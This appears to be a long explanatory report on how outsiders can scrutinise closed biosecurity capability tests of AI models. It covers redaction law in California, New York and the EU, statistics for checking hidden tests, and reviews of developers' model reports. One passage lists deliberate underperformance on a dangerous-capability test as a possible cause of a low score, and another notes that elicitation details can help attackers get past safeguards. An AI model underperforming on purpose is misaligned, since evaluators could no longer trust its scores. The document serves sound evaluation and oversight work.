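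OpenAI's scores allow a rough check of this kind. Astra's score on TroubleshootingBench rises by 15 points if its refusals count as correct, so it refused about 15% of the questions. Unless OpenAI tested a version with looser safeguards than the public gets, it trained Astra to treat most of these questions as safe to answer. Contamination would then be the main reason for keeping them secret, and OpenAI could publish them when it retires the test.

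BioTIER sorts prompts, but much of what a test owner might publish is not a prompt. A list of topics or a chart of the steps where a model beats experts could be an attention hazard without resembling any of the 398 entries. SecureBio has to rely on consultation in such cases, and its statement of principles doesn't name those consulted or explain what happens when they disagree. BioTIER also covers only biology so far, although SecureBio plans to extend it to chemical, radiological and nuclear topics.

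Most outsiders also cannot check how SecureBio applies the rule, because it gives BioTIER only to AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers, on request. That is reasonable for a file of dangerous questions, but a member of the public who doubts that a withheld item belongs in the refusal set has to trust SecureBio about both the item and the set.

Borderline cases are probably the hardest to judge. SecureBio ran BioTIER on 52 models from 10 developers and found that the harmless prompts models wrongly refused were usually right next to a dangerous area. Fifteen experts working by consensus should do better than a chatbot, but they would be most likely to disagree about questions near the boundary, and a cautious owner will withhold a question when in doubt.

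In the same experiment, models refused anywhere from under 10% to almost 100% of the dangerous prompts. Even the most cautious of the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, refused less than half. SecureBio concludes that strong safeguards on closed models give little practical security while capable, permissive open models are freely available. This argument applies only partly to withholding an answer key. An attacker can already get some reply to most of these questions, but BioTIER records only whether a model refuses, and SecureBio has yet to add scoring for the quality of the replies. An attacker with fifteen plausible suggestions from an open model would still gain something from a key that identifies the correct one.

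### Public claims from unseen evidence

When evidence of a danger is itself dangerous to share, the people who hold it have to ask others to believe them without seeing it. An online exchange in 2023 illustrated the problem. A critic went through the papers behind a set of policy proposals on open-weight models and concluded that none of them showed that current models increased the risk of a biological attack. A commenter who worked at SecureBio, and who disclosed funding from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, agreed and said it would be good to see one of the studies repeated with a control group working without a language model.

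But the commenter also thought the critic should have considered that people who work on biological risk often have evidence they believe would be dangerous to share, such as a realistic route by which a non-expert could make the 1918 influenza virus. Their views rest partly on things they can't publish. The commenter granted that this is a very difficult situation, because outsiders can't correct someone who has misread a secret example.

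The critic replied that an organisation that wants laws passed on the strength of secret information has to be above reproach in its reasoning, funding and freedom from bias. Any reasoning it publishes should be easy to follow and include ways to prove it false. The organisation should also invite trusted people who disagree to work with it, and pay them for their time. The commenter doubted that secret grounds for a law were so extraordinary, because laws on nuclear secrets and spying often rest on what intelligence agencies know. Another participant cited the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as an example of secret information that turns up when those in power want it.

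The case for making developers liable for misuse of open-weight models rested on several claims: models without safeguards would soon add to the risk if they didn't already, safeguards could work, anyone can easily remove them from an open-weight model, and liability would give developers better incentives. The commenter said that only the first drew on information that would be hazardous to publish, so readers could judge the rest for themselves.

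Even that step needed less secrecy than it seems. The critic and the commenter both noticed that there was no comparison with people who had no model. An attacker would learn nothing about growing a virus from such a comparison, and RAND and OpenAI have both published one. A secret route to the 1918 virus may be good evidence that a route exists, but a claim about AI also needs evidence that a chatbot shortens the route, which the secret route doesn't provide.

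Hazard can excuse a researcher from publishing the route but seldom from publishing the comparison. When something essential does have to stay secret, the people who have read it may have excellent reasons for their belief, but everyone else has to rely on their word. Their number, independence and record of being right then matter far more than they would with open evidence. The critic's suggestion of paying opponents to take part is therefore a good one, because an opponent who changes their mind after reading the file is more persuasive than a tenth colleague. In many countries some legislators may read secret intelligence before they vote, although the Iraq claims show that secret evidence can still mislead a government. Whether any official may read the material withheld from AI tests depends on the law.

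### Redaction rules in California, New York and the EU

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53, 2025) covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved, before or when they release a new model. Catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

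New York followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. After an amendment the governor signed on 27 March 2026, its requirements for published reports are nearly identical to California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The EU's detailed rules are in a code of practice that the European Commission (2025) published for developers of general-purpose AI. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission says that the safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

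| | What a developer may remove from the public version | What the developer must say about it | Who may see the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with the law | The character of the redaction and the justification for it, as far as the reason for redacting allows | The developer keeps it for five years; the redaction clause gives no official a right to read it |
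| RAISE Act, as amended | The same | The same | The same |
| EU code, safety chapter | Content that would undermine safety or security measures, and sensitive commercial information | The public-summary rule sets no duty to explain | The EU's AI Office, in full unless national security law requires redaction |

The two American states' lists cover three of the four grounds. The trade secrets exception covers commercial reasons, the public safety exception covers hazards, and the exceptions for national security and compliance with other laws cover classification. Neither state mentions contamination, so a developer that removed a harmless question only to keep it out of training data would have to call the question a trade secret or argue that public safety depends on an uncontaminated test. The second argument has some merit, but it would extend the public safety exception to every question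 in every dangerous capability test.

The issue may seldom come up in practice, because both states ask only for summaries. A developer can write that it tested the model on private biology questions and found no score above its threshold. That sentence contains no redaction, so the developer has none to describe or justify. The duty to explain applies when a developer removes material from a document, and a developer that never mentions its answer keys appears to owe the public no explanation for leaving them out.

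Where the duty does apply, it is fairly weak. A developer that blacks out the name of a virus must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, for instance by stating that it removed the name of a pathogen for public safety. But it must do so only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so a serious enough hazard can also excuse the explanation. Neither state requires the developer to say whether the missing material would change the conclusion, which matters most to a reader. SecureBio has promised to say this in its own reports whenever it redacts.

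The definition of catastrophic risk in both laws excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. Lawmakers accepted much the same argument about model outputs that critics make about test items based on published papers. The redaction clauses have no matching exception, so a developer could cite public safety to remove a question that restates a journal article, as long as it could argue that the removal was necessary.

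Two other provisions help enforce the rules. First, both states prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made reasonably and in good faith. In New York, a large developer that breaks this rule faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Second, developers must keep the unredacted text for five years. If an attorney general suspected that a developer had cited public safety to hide a bad test, a court could presumably order the developer to produce the original, though by then the model would have been on the market for months or years.

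New York at first went further. The version the governor signed in December 2025 required large developers to make unredacted copies of their safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. The amendment repealed that article and replaced it with the Californian redaction clause. A safety protocol describes how a company manages risk and need not contain any test questions, so officials lost less than if they had given up a right to read the tests. But they did lose the ability to compare the public version with the original without first bringing a case.

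Large developers must send officials in both states regular confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models. The states limit which staff may read the summaries and exempt them from public records requests. But officials who read a summary learn only about as much about the underlying test as the developer chose to include.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the thinking behind SB 53. The law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. When companies withhold test content, however, the redaction clause relies heavily on trust and provides little verification. The law may change. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin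 2026) reports that OpenAI opposed the law before it passed but asked California to strengthen it after the July break-in.

The EU code requires less disclosure to the public than to officials, who receive much more. Companies that sign it publish a summary of the model report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and the summary need only describe the results and safeguards at a high level. The European Commission's AI Office receives the whole report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the company has acted in good faith and sent an interim version. Companies may redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it, not to guard against hazard or contamination or to protect commercial secrets. An American developer might therefore have to withhold something that the US government had classified.

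The full report must also contain more than a state official in California would see. It describes the tasks in each test, the scoring, the elicitation and any human baselines. For each relevant test, the company must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and more if the AI Office asks. An AI Office official could therefore read five questions from a closed biology test along with the model's answers.

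If one question in ten had a faulty answer key, a random sample of five would include at least one of them only about 41% of the time. The required samples consist of inputs and outputs, so an official would probably have to ask for the answer key or rubric. An official without a background in virology could confirm that the questions exist and that the model answered them, but would struggle to judge whether the marking was right.

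GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that companies have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risk and report it to the AI Office. Because they use different methods, baselines and formats, officials may be unable to compare two reports even when they can read both in full. The office gained the power to press for more only recently. It could begin enforcing the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

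## Which parts of a validity claim can be checked without seeing the questions

Unlike the EU's AI Office, most readers of a model report can't ask the developer for sample questions. But they can check several steps between a score and the conclusion based on it if the evaluator publishes some statistics, containing no virology, on how the test performed.

Suppose an evaluator has a closed test of 40 troubleshooting questions about a dangerous virus. An autograder marks every answer right or wrong. The evaluator treats a score of 50% or more as a reason for stronger safeguards, because that is what a typical virologist scored. It keeps the questions and the answer key secret and publishes the following:

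| Part of the test | What the evaluator publishes |
|---|---|
| Items | 45 written; 5 dropped because reviewers disagreed about the answer; 40 used, with four on each of 10 laboratory procedures |
| Scores | New model: 24 of 40 (60%). Previous model: 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Autograder | Compared with one virologist's marks, it accepted 18 of 20 right answers and rejected 16 of 20 wrong ones |
| Human graders | A second virologist agreed with the first on 34 of those 40 answers |
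| Expert ratings | For each item number, how many of 12 experts called the item essential |
| Results grid | For each item number, which of 17 models got it right |

### Sampling error

The 40 questions are a sample of all the questions the evaluator could have written about this kind of work. The new model scored 60% on them, but it would probably have scored a little more or less on another 40. The standard error measures how much the score typically varies from one such sample to the next:

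standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the new model, which scored 60% on 40 questions, this is √(0.6 × 0.4/40), or 7.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, which here is about 15 points, so it runs from 45% to 75%. The interval includes the 50% threshold, so the result is compatible with a model slightly below the threshold and with one far above it.

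In its blog post *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department, ISED, asks for confidence intervals in almost all evaluations. In its example, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right and the interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that gets 87 right may be no better. The simple formula gives 76% to 90%. ISED's figures match the Wilson interval, which suits short tests and extreme scores better. For the new model, the Wilson interval is 45% to 74%, so little changes.

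An outsider can calculate the 95% confidence interval around a score from only the score and the number of questions. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many questions, which is expensive when virologists must write them all. At a score of 60%, an interval of 5 points either way would take about 370 questions.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but these 40 come in groups of four, each about one procedure. A model that knows a procedure well will probably get most of the four questions about it right. If answers about the same procedure have a correlation of 0.3, the 40 questions contain only as much information as 40/(1 + 3 × 0.3), or 21, independent ones, and the interval grows to 21 points either way. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench has a similar structure, with three questions on each of 52 protocols. By the simple formula, Astra's score of 48.44%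 has an interval of 8 points either way, which is well above the 36.4% threshold. In the worst case, where Astra always got all three questions on a protocol right or all three wrong, the interval would be 14 points either way and would just reach the threshold. The true interval is presumably between 8 and 14 points either way.

The new model's 10-point lead over the previous one is also uncertain. Both models answered the same 40 questions, and the results grid shows that the new model got six right that the previous one missed, and missed two that the previous one got right. Using the same questions narrows the interval on the lead to about 14 points either way, compared with 22 if the models had taken different 40-question tests, but the interval still includes zero.

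These intervals assume that the model took the test once, and they already allow for the chance that it would answer the same question differently if asked again. They would not fit a score that was the best of several attempts, so readers need to know how many attempts there were, which McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state. The intervals also don't account for bias in how the questions were written. If the evaluator wrote only easy questions, adding more of them would make the score more precise without showing how the model handles harder ones.

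### Grading error

An autograder can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. Its sensitivity (Se) is the chance that it marks a right answer right, and its specificity (Sp) is the chance that it marks a wrong answer wrong. If s is the true share of right answers, the score to expect is:

observed score = s × Se + (1 − s)(1 − Sp)

The first part of the sum comes from right answers that the autograder recognises, and the second from wrong answers that it lets through. The evaluator measured both rates by having a virologist grade 40 answers by hand. The autograder accepted 18 of the 20 that she judged right, so its sensitivity is 0.9, and rejected 16 of the 20 that she judged wrong, so its specificity is 0.8. A reader can now work backwards from the previous model's 50%:

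s = (observed score + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1) = (0.5 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.3/0.7 = 0.43

The previous model probably got about 17 of the 40 questions right. The autograder marked about 15 of those correct, along with about 5 wrong answers, giving a raw score of 20. That meets the 50% threshold, but the corrected score falls short. Correction also lowers the new model's score from 60% to 57%.

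Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, take this correction from a 1978 paper on imperfect screening tests and point out that the direction of the error depends on how good the model is. With the error rates here, the autograder inflates scores when the true share is below 67% and lowers them when it is above. This is because the autograder marks some wrong answers as right, which affects weak models more, and some right answers as wrong, which affects strong models more. A model that truly got 95% right would appear to score about 87%. On a dangerous capability test, an autograder like this makes the most capable models look somewhat safer than they are.

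The reader also needs to know whether the same autograder marked the virologists' answers. If it did, and made mistakes at the same rates, their 50% also corresponds to a true 43%, and the previous model reached the threshold after all. The rates may differ, however, because some autograders score answers from their own model family too highly. An evaluator should therefore measure error rates separately for human and model answers.

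The correction removes a bias but makes the estimate less certain. Lee and colleagues give the variance as:

variance of s = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − s)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + s² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here p is the observed score, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers that the virologist graded by hand, 20 of each. For the previous model, the corrected score of 43% has an interval of about 28 points either way, compared with 15 for the raw score. Grading ten times as many answers by hand would narrow the interval only to about 23 points either way, because the test still has only 40 questions. With a test this short, the virologist might as well grade all the answers herself. Autograders make more sense for tests with hundreds of questions or many repeated runs.

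*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction for an autograder's errors becomes unstable when its sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. If they were 0.6 and 0.5, a model that got everything wrong would score 50% on average, and a model that got everything right would score 60%. On a 40-question test, one extra answer marked right would then move the corrected estimate by 25 points. A developer could truthfully report comparing such an autograder with human experts, so readers need the error rates themselves. The Astra card doesn't give them for TroubleshootingBench.

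An evaluator could let outsiders measure the autograder's error rates by publishing a set of harmless questions, such as the yeast question, with models' answers, the virologist's marks and the autograder's marks. Lee and colleagues show that their correction stays unbiased when the share of right answers differs between the hand-graded set and the real test, as long as the error rates are the same in both. But outsiders could not confirm that the autograder errs as often on virus questions as on yeast questions.

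### Agreement between graders

Lee and colleagues state that the correction assumes the virologist's marks are correct. That is a large assumption in laboratory troubleshooting. For example, the technician who blamed a bad batch of enzyme for the lost yeast DNA would have marked some answers differently from the scientist who wrote the rubric.

The evaluator therefore had a second virologist grade the same 40 answers without seeing the first one's marks. They agreed on 34, or 85%, but some of that is luck. If each of them had tossed a coin for every answer, they would have agreed on about half. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, takes account of this:

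κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each grader marks an answer right. Both virologists marked 20 of the 40 answers right, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5. Their observed agreement was 0.85, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.7. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

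Simple percentage agreement can mislead badly when a test is hard. Suppose a weak model answers the 40 questions, and the two virologists each mark a different four answers right. They agree that the other 32 are wrong, so a report could state 80% agreement, even though they never agree that an answer is right. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.82, which is higher than the observed 0.80, so kappa is slightly below zero.

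McCaslin and colleagues ask evaluators to publish a statistic of this kind, and to report whether graders could tell which answers came from a model and how they settled disagreements. In their sample text, three graders disagree on 23% of the questions, discuss them, and leave out 7% of the responses because they can't reach consensus. The procedure is sensible, but the remaining answers show less disagreement than the original set did.

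The closed test lost five questions in a similar way before anyone took it. They may have been badly written, or they may have been the ones that depended most on tacit knowledge, where experienced people tend to disagree. Based on the published numbers, the new model would have scored between 53% (24 of 45) and 64% (29 of 45) with those questions included, depending on how many of the five it got right.

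Graders who share a faulty rubric will agree with each other, so a strict rubric that rejects the enzyme answer could produce a kappa close to 1.

### Expert ratings of the items

An outsider can't judge whether a hidden question is relevant, but people who have seen it can rate it, and the evaluator can publish the ratings. Charles Lawshe, a psychologist, proposed a method for this in 1975 for tests of job applicants. For the closed test, the evaluator asks 12 experts about each item in turn. The question is whether the skill it tests is essential for a novice trying to make the virus, useful but not essential, or not necessary. Lawshe's content validity ratio is:

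CVR = (nₑ − N/2)/(N/2)

Here N is the number of experts and nₑ is the number who answer "essential". The ratio runs from −1, when nobody does, through 0, when exactly half do, to 1, when everybody does. If 9 of the 12 experts call an item essential, the ratio is (9 − 6)/6, or 0.5.

Whether 0.5 is high enough depends on the size of the panel. In *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, Ayre and Scally (2014) calculated how many votes an item needs to make chance an unlikely explanation. If each expert is equally likely to vote either way, nine or more of 12 will call an item essential about 7% of the time, above the usual 5% limit. Ten or more will do so about 2% of the time, so a panel of 12 needs ten votes, or a ratio of 0.667. Panels of five, six or seven have to be unanimous. A 2012 recalculation by other researchers had put the required number one vote lower for every panel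 size, an error that Ayre and Scally traced to a misreading of the software's output.

That one vote makes a difference over a whole test. If all 12 experts voted at random on the 40 items, about three items would get nine votes or more, but fewer than one would get ten or more. Beating chance is still a low standard, because recruited experts seldom vote at random. Ten votes on an item are unlikely to be chance, but they don't show that real novices fail because they lack the skill.

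Suppose the ratings come out as follows:

| Votes for "essential", out of 12 | Items | New model's right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 16 | 8 |
| 9 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 8 | 6 |
| **Total** | **40** | **24** |

The experts' votes for each item are much more useful than a single figure for the whole test, because the figure depends on how it is calculated. *The content validity index* (2006), a critique of how nursing researchers calculate such figures, found two methods in use. One averages the experts' approval over all items, and the other gives the share of items that every expert approved. On the closed test, the first method gives 80% and the second gives 25%, and either could appear in a report as the test's content validity.

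The last column of the table comes from the results grid. The new model got 13 of the 26 items with ten or more votes right (50%) and 11 of the other 14 (79%), so much of its overall score of 60% comes from items the experts thought less important. This is only weak evidence, because with 26 items the interval around the 50% is 19 points either way. The breakdown is still useful, and it avoids the attention hazard of reporting scores by topic, because readers see item numbers and vote counts but not subjects.

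Expert ratings of the questions don't show what the test leaves out. All 12 experts might rate all 40 questions essential even if every question is about growing the virus and none is about purifying it. To check for gaps, the evaluator could ask the experts, before they see any questions, to list the steps where novices fail, and then publish how many of those steps the test covers. Reporting that it covers six of nine would show readers that there are gaps without telling an attacker where they are. This fits ISED's recommendation for closed tests on weapons, which is to publish how the evaluator built and validated the dataset, with some metadata and possibly some invented examples.

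### Correlation with public tests

Outsiders can also compare results on the closed test with results on public ones. The grid covers 17 models, and most of them probably have public scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of weapons-related knowledge. If the closed test measures biological knowledge, models that do well on WMDP's biology questions should also do well on the closed test. A correlation of 0.81, for example, would look like good evidence that it does.

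The trouble is that models that are good at one thing tend to be good at everything. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. *Safetywashing* (2024) tested WMDP itself on an earlier generation of models. Scores on its biology part had a correlation of 87.5% in size with general capability. (The sign was negative, because the paper reversed the scale so that more knowledge gave a lower score.)

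If the closed test and WMDP each have a correlation of 0.9 with general ability, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, between them. The partial correlation, with general ability held constant, would then be zero. A mathematics benchmark that also had a correlation of 0.9 with general ability would correlate just as strongly with the closed test.

*AI Cartography* (2026) describes a bifactor model, which divides the variation in each item between a general factor and a factor specific to the item's benchmark. The specific factor would show what the closed test adds beyond the general factor. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the analysis must also include model size. In his data from a public leaderboard, the dominant ability that standard methods extracted seemed to largely reflect size.

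Both approaches need results from many models, and few owners of closed tests will have run theirs on enough. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) analyzed 29 models' answers to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a hard benchmark that covers many academic subjects. That was too few models for some standard analyses. Subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variance in the main patterns of the models' answers, although the data could not rule out weak differences between subjects. Results from 17 models on 40 questions would provide even less evidence.

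Correlations between benchmark scores are useful for finding a model that doesn't fit the usual pattern. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that a single number for general capability predicts benchmark scores well, except for some specialised models. If a new model's public scores predict 85% on the closed test and it gets 60%, the gap needs explaining. The model may have refused questions, the evaluator may have elicited it poorly, or the developer may have trained it to fail. The explanation may also be innocent, such as the developer having removed virology papers from the training data. Outsiders can't tell from the scores which explanation is right, but they can ask about the specific gap.

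An outsider can use the grid in a similar way to find suspicious items. Stronger models are normally more likely to get a question right. If the eight weakest of the 17 models get an item right and the nine strongest get it wrong, the answer key may have an error, and the outsider can tell the evaluator without seeing the question.

General ability is less of a problem when the test-takers are people. If virologists score 50% on the closed test and equally qualified chemists score 15%, the difference probably comes from knowing virology. An evaluator that already has a baseline from virologists could get this evidence by recruiting a group of equally qualified chemists.

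### Hidden questions and hidden requirements

Coding benchmarks have long used hidden tests to check programs that a model writes from a description. In an appendix on one such benchmark, *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes test instances, which the owner may hide, from the requirements they enforce, which the owner should publish. Suppose a task asks for a program that reads JSON and CSV files. A hidden test may use a JSON file that the model has never seen. But if a hidden test also requires the program to read YAML files, the model fails because nobody told it to support that format.

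Researchers who examined CooperBench, a benchmark with 652 pairs of programming tasks, concluded that the hidden tests for 183 of the pairs enforced something that the public description didn't support or left unclear. The tests for eleven pairs failed any program that didn't produce the exact error message "Editing failed", which the description never mentioned.

Du and colleagues were testing their own system on CooperBench, so they had an interest in the result. Before they removed the faulty pairs, their system scored 63.0% and its best rival 63.5%. Afterwards, their system led 79.1% to 74.4%. The individual faults they list look real, but the change in ranking is a good reason to have someone else decide which items to drop.

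The rule that evaluators may hide test instances but should publish requirements works well for biological tests. Each question about a virus is an instance, so the evaluator can hide it. But suppose the rubrics give no marks to an answer that lists more than three possible causes. That limit is a requirement, so it should be published. A model that knows the right cause but lists five will fail the question, which makes it look less dangerous than it is. Publishing the limit would reveal nothing about the virus, and it would not spoil the test, because a model that knows the limit still has to know the answer.

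A reviewer with access to the test can check whether the rubrics keep to the published rules. *TestJack* (2026) counts a requirement as explicit if an auditor can quote the sentence that states it. A reviewer who applied this criterion to the closed test could produce another publishable number, such as "36 of the 40 rubrics award points only for things that the question or the general instructions ask for". *BackendForge* (2026) made a similar check before using its hidden tests. An AI agent took each candidate test that the reference program had failed, compared it with the written specification, and rejected 113 of them, mostly because they asked for more than the specification did.

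Sometimes stating a requirement gives away the answer. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether models can fix software and prove that the fix works, found a minority of tasks that could not be described completely without revealing the fix. In the yeast question, a strict rubric gives the point only to answers that name the missing ethanol, but asking the model to name the missing ingredient would reveal that one was missing. The evaluator can avoid this by adding the same general instruction to all 40 questions, such as "name the specific cause, not a category of causes", which gives no hint about any one of them.

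### What the numbers leave open

Cryptographic methods and random sampling of items can help to check whether an evaluator reported its results honestly. But the conclusion that the model could get a novice past the failures that stop novices might be false even if the evaluator honestly reported excellent results, with a narrow interval, a kappa of 0.9 and 12 votes out of 12 for every item.

The 12 experts voted on what they believe holds novices back, and experts often forget which parts of their work were once hard. Most novices may fail before they reach any of the 40 problems, because they can't keep their cell cultures free of bacteria or can't get the materials. Even unanimous votes would show only that the experts share a belief. Testing that belief would require watching novices work on a harmless substitute task.

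The answer key could contain an error that the results don't reveal. If the standard textbooks give a mistaken explanation, the person who wrote the key, both graders and all 17 models probably learned it from them. The models would then score well, and the graders would agree. To find the error, someone would have to read the question and know the correct explanation, or do the experiment.

The choice of experts is the hardest part to check from the numbers, because a poor choice can improve the agreement scores. Twelve former colleagues who learned the same methods in one laboratory will agree more often than twelve strangers, which raises both kappa and Lawshe's ratio. McCaslin and colleagues ask evaluators to report graders' qualifications, affiliations and recruitment, and warn that recruitment can introduce bias. A reader could learn from those details that all 12 came from one laboratory,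 but finding out whether 12 experts recruited elsewhere would have voted the same way would require showing them the questions.

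## What outside readers have found in published evaluation reports

Few evaluators publish everything in the 40-question example. Since 2025, several outside groups have reviewed model reports to see what developers disclose about their dangerous capability tests, and have often found that even basic, harmless details are missing.

### The STREAM checklist

The most detailed tool for this kind of reading is STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025. It grew out of a checklist that one of them, Luca Righetti, had made for reports on CBRN tests. Three lead writers each expanded the checklist separately and combined their drafts. They then revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

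| Group | Criteria | One of the things a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | An example question with an answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Whether anyone compared the autograder with human graders |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which version of the model took the test, and with which safeguards |
| Model performance | 3 | The uncertainty in the score and the number of runs |
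| Baseline | 5 | Who the human participants were and how the evaluator recruited them |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

A grader scores each criterion 1 point if it is satisfied, half a point if it is partially satisfied, and 0 if it is not. Each criterion has a minimum, which earns the half point, and further requirements for full credit. For uncertainty, the minimum is to report a measure such as a 95% confidence interval, and full credit also requires stating how many times the evaluator ran the test. The grader scores each benchmark in a report separately, but can score the last group of criteria once for the whole report.

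The closed 40-question virus test would do well in the second group because its owner published the number of questions, the autograder's error rates and the agreement between graders. It would do badly elsewhere because the owner gave no example question, didn't describe the prompting, and reported a typical virologist's score without stating how many virologists took the test or how long they had.

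McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies every criterion. Taken literally, this means that a report that omits only how long the developer's safety team had to consider the results would fail, as would one that omits the scores. The individual grades are therefore more useful than the overall verdict.

A developer gets credit only for information in the model report itself. If it uses a benchmark from a published paper and leaves out the human scores, it gets no credit for them, even though a reader could look them up. This is because developers often change a benchmark before using it, and those changes wouldn't appear in the paper.

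STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could describe a poor test perfectly and get full marks. The developer would lose no points if every question contained a clue to its answer, as the yeast question does, although a reader might spot the problem in the example question. The standard covers only benchmarks, not red-teaming or uplift studies. A developer that withholds a sensitive detail still gets credit for it if an independent party has seen the detail and vouches for it.

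### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses the STREAM standard to grade the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports were published before STREAM, so the developers could not have followed it. Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed. Some other companies had published no report for their main model, or too little to grade, so the results probably make the industry look better than it was.

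For most tests, two of the researchers graded the report independently and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, usually by consensus and occasionally by majority vote. They sent the grades to the companies' safety teams for objections before finishing. For lack of time, only one of them did the initial grading of the Gemini report. All three had helped to write STREAM. The main text doesn't include how often the two graders agreed, although STREAM calls for test owners to give that figure.

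Reed and colleagues used 23 criteria rather than 28, presumably because some of the 28 are alternatives. For example, a test has either human graders or an autograder. Merging such pairs leaves 23, though fewer apply to some tests.

| Report | Test | Criteria met at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks (its best result) | 11 of 23 |
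| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology troubleshooting, and WMDP (its joint best results) | 5 of 19 |

No developer met much more than half of the criteria for any test in the table. The three reports left out different things, so they did better as a group: 16 of the 23 criteria were met at least in part by one or more reports, and eight of those were met in full. For example, the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals for the virology test but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores but no labelled intervals. Each developer had evidently judged that the details it published were safe to release, so the danger of publishing them can't explain why the others left them out.

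Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it was somewhat better than those models but not how it compared with human experts. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other papers and found that Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the rest.

### What no developer reported

None of the three reports met any of the other seven criteria, even in part. Reed and colleagues single out three of these criteria: example questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what would have falsified the developer's conclusion.

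Anthropic published no examples from its "Bioweapons knowledge questions", a private set of 33 questions from the consultancy Deloitte. It described the set as a test of knowledge about biological weapons, including "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". From this description alone, Reed and colleagues could not tell whether the questions require facts or planning, whether they are precise or open-ended, or whether a good answer is a summary or a detailed technical procedure.

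These differences determine what a score means. On the harmless subject of yeast DNA, one test might cover facts such as what the wash solution does, while another might require a complete plan for purifying DNA in a badly equipped laboratory. A model could score 90% on the first test by remembering a textbook, which would worry hardly anyone. The same score on the second would mean much more. A reader who knows only the subject and the number of questions can't tell which kind of test Anthropic ran.

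The risk that an example would be hazardous or contaminate the test is not a strong reason to publish no examples at all, though it may have worried developers. A developer can black out the name of a pathogen, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study, and publishing one question does little to contaminate the other 32.

Developers have a better reason to keep the details of elicitation secret, since some could help attackers get past a model's safeguards and others have commercial value. But readers need at least some of these details, because a developer that tested its model with a single plain prompt may report a much lower score than an attacker could get with a few weeks of effort.

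A falsification condition is a statement of the results that would have led the developer to a different conclusion. In the sample text by McCaslin and colleagues, a fictional developer tells the British and American government institutes before testing that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One is that the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks, and another is that it raises novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.

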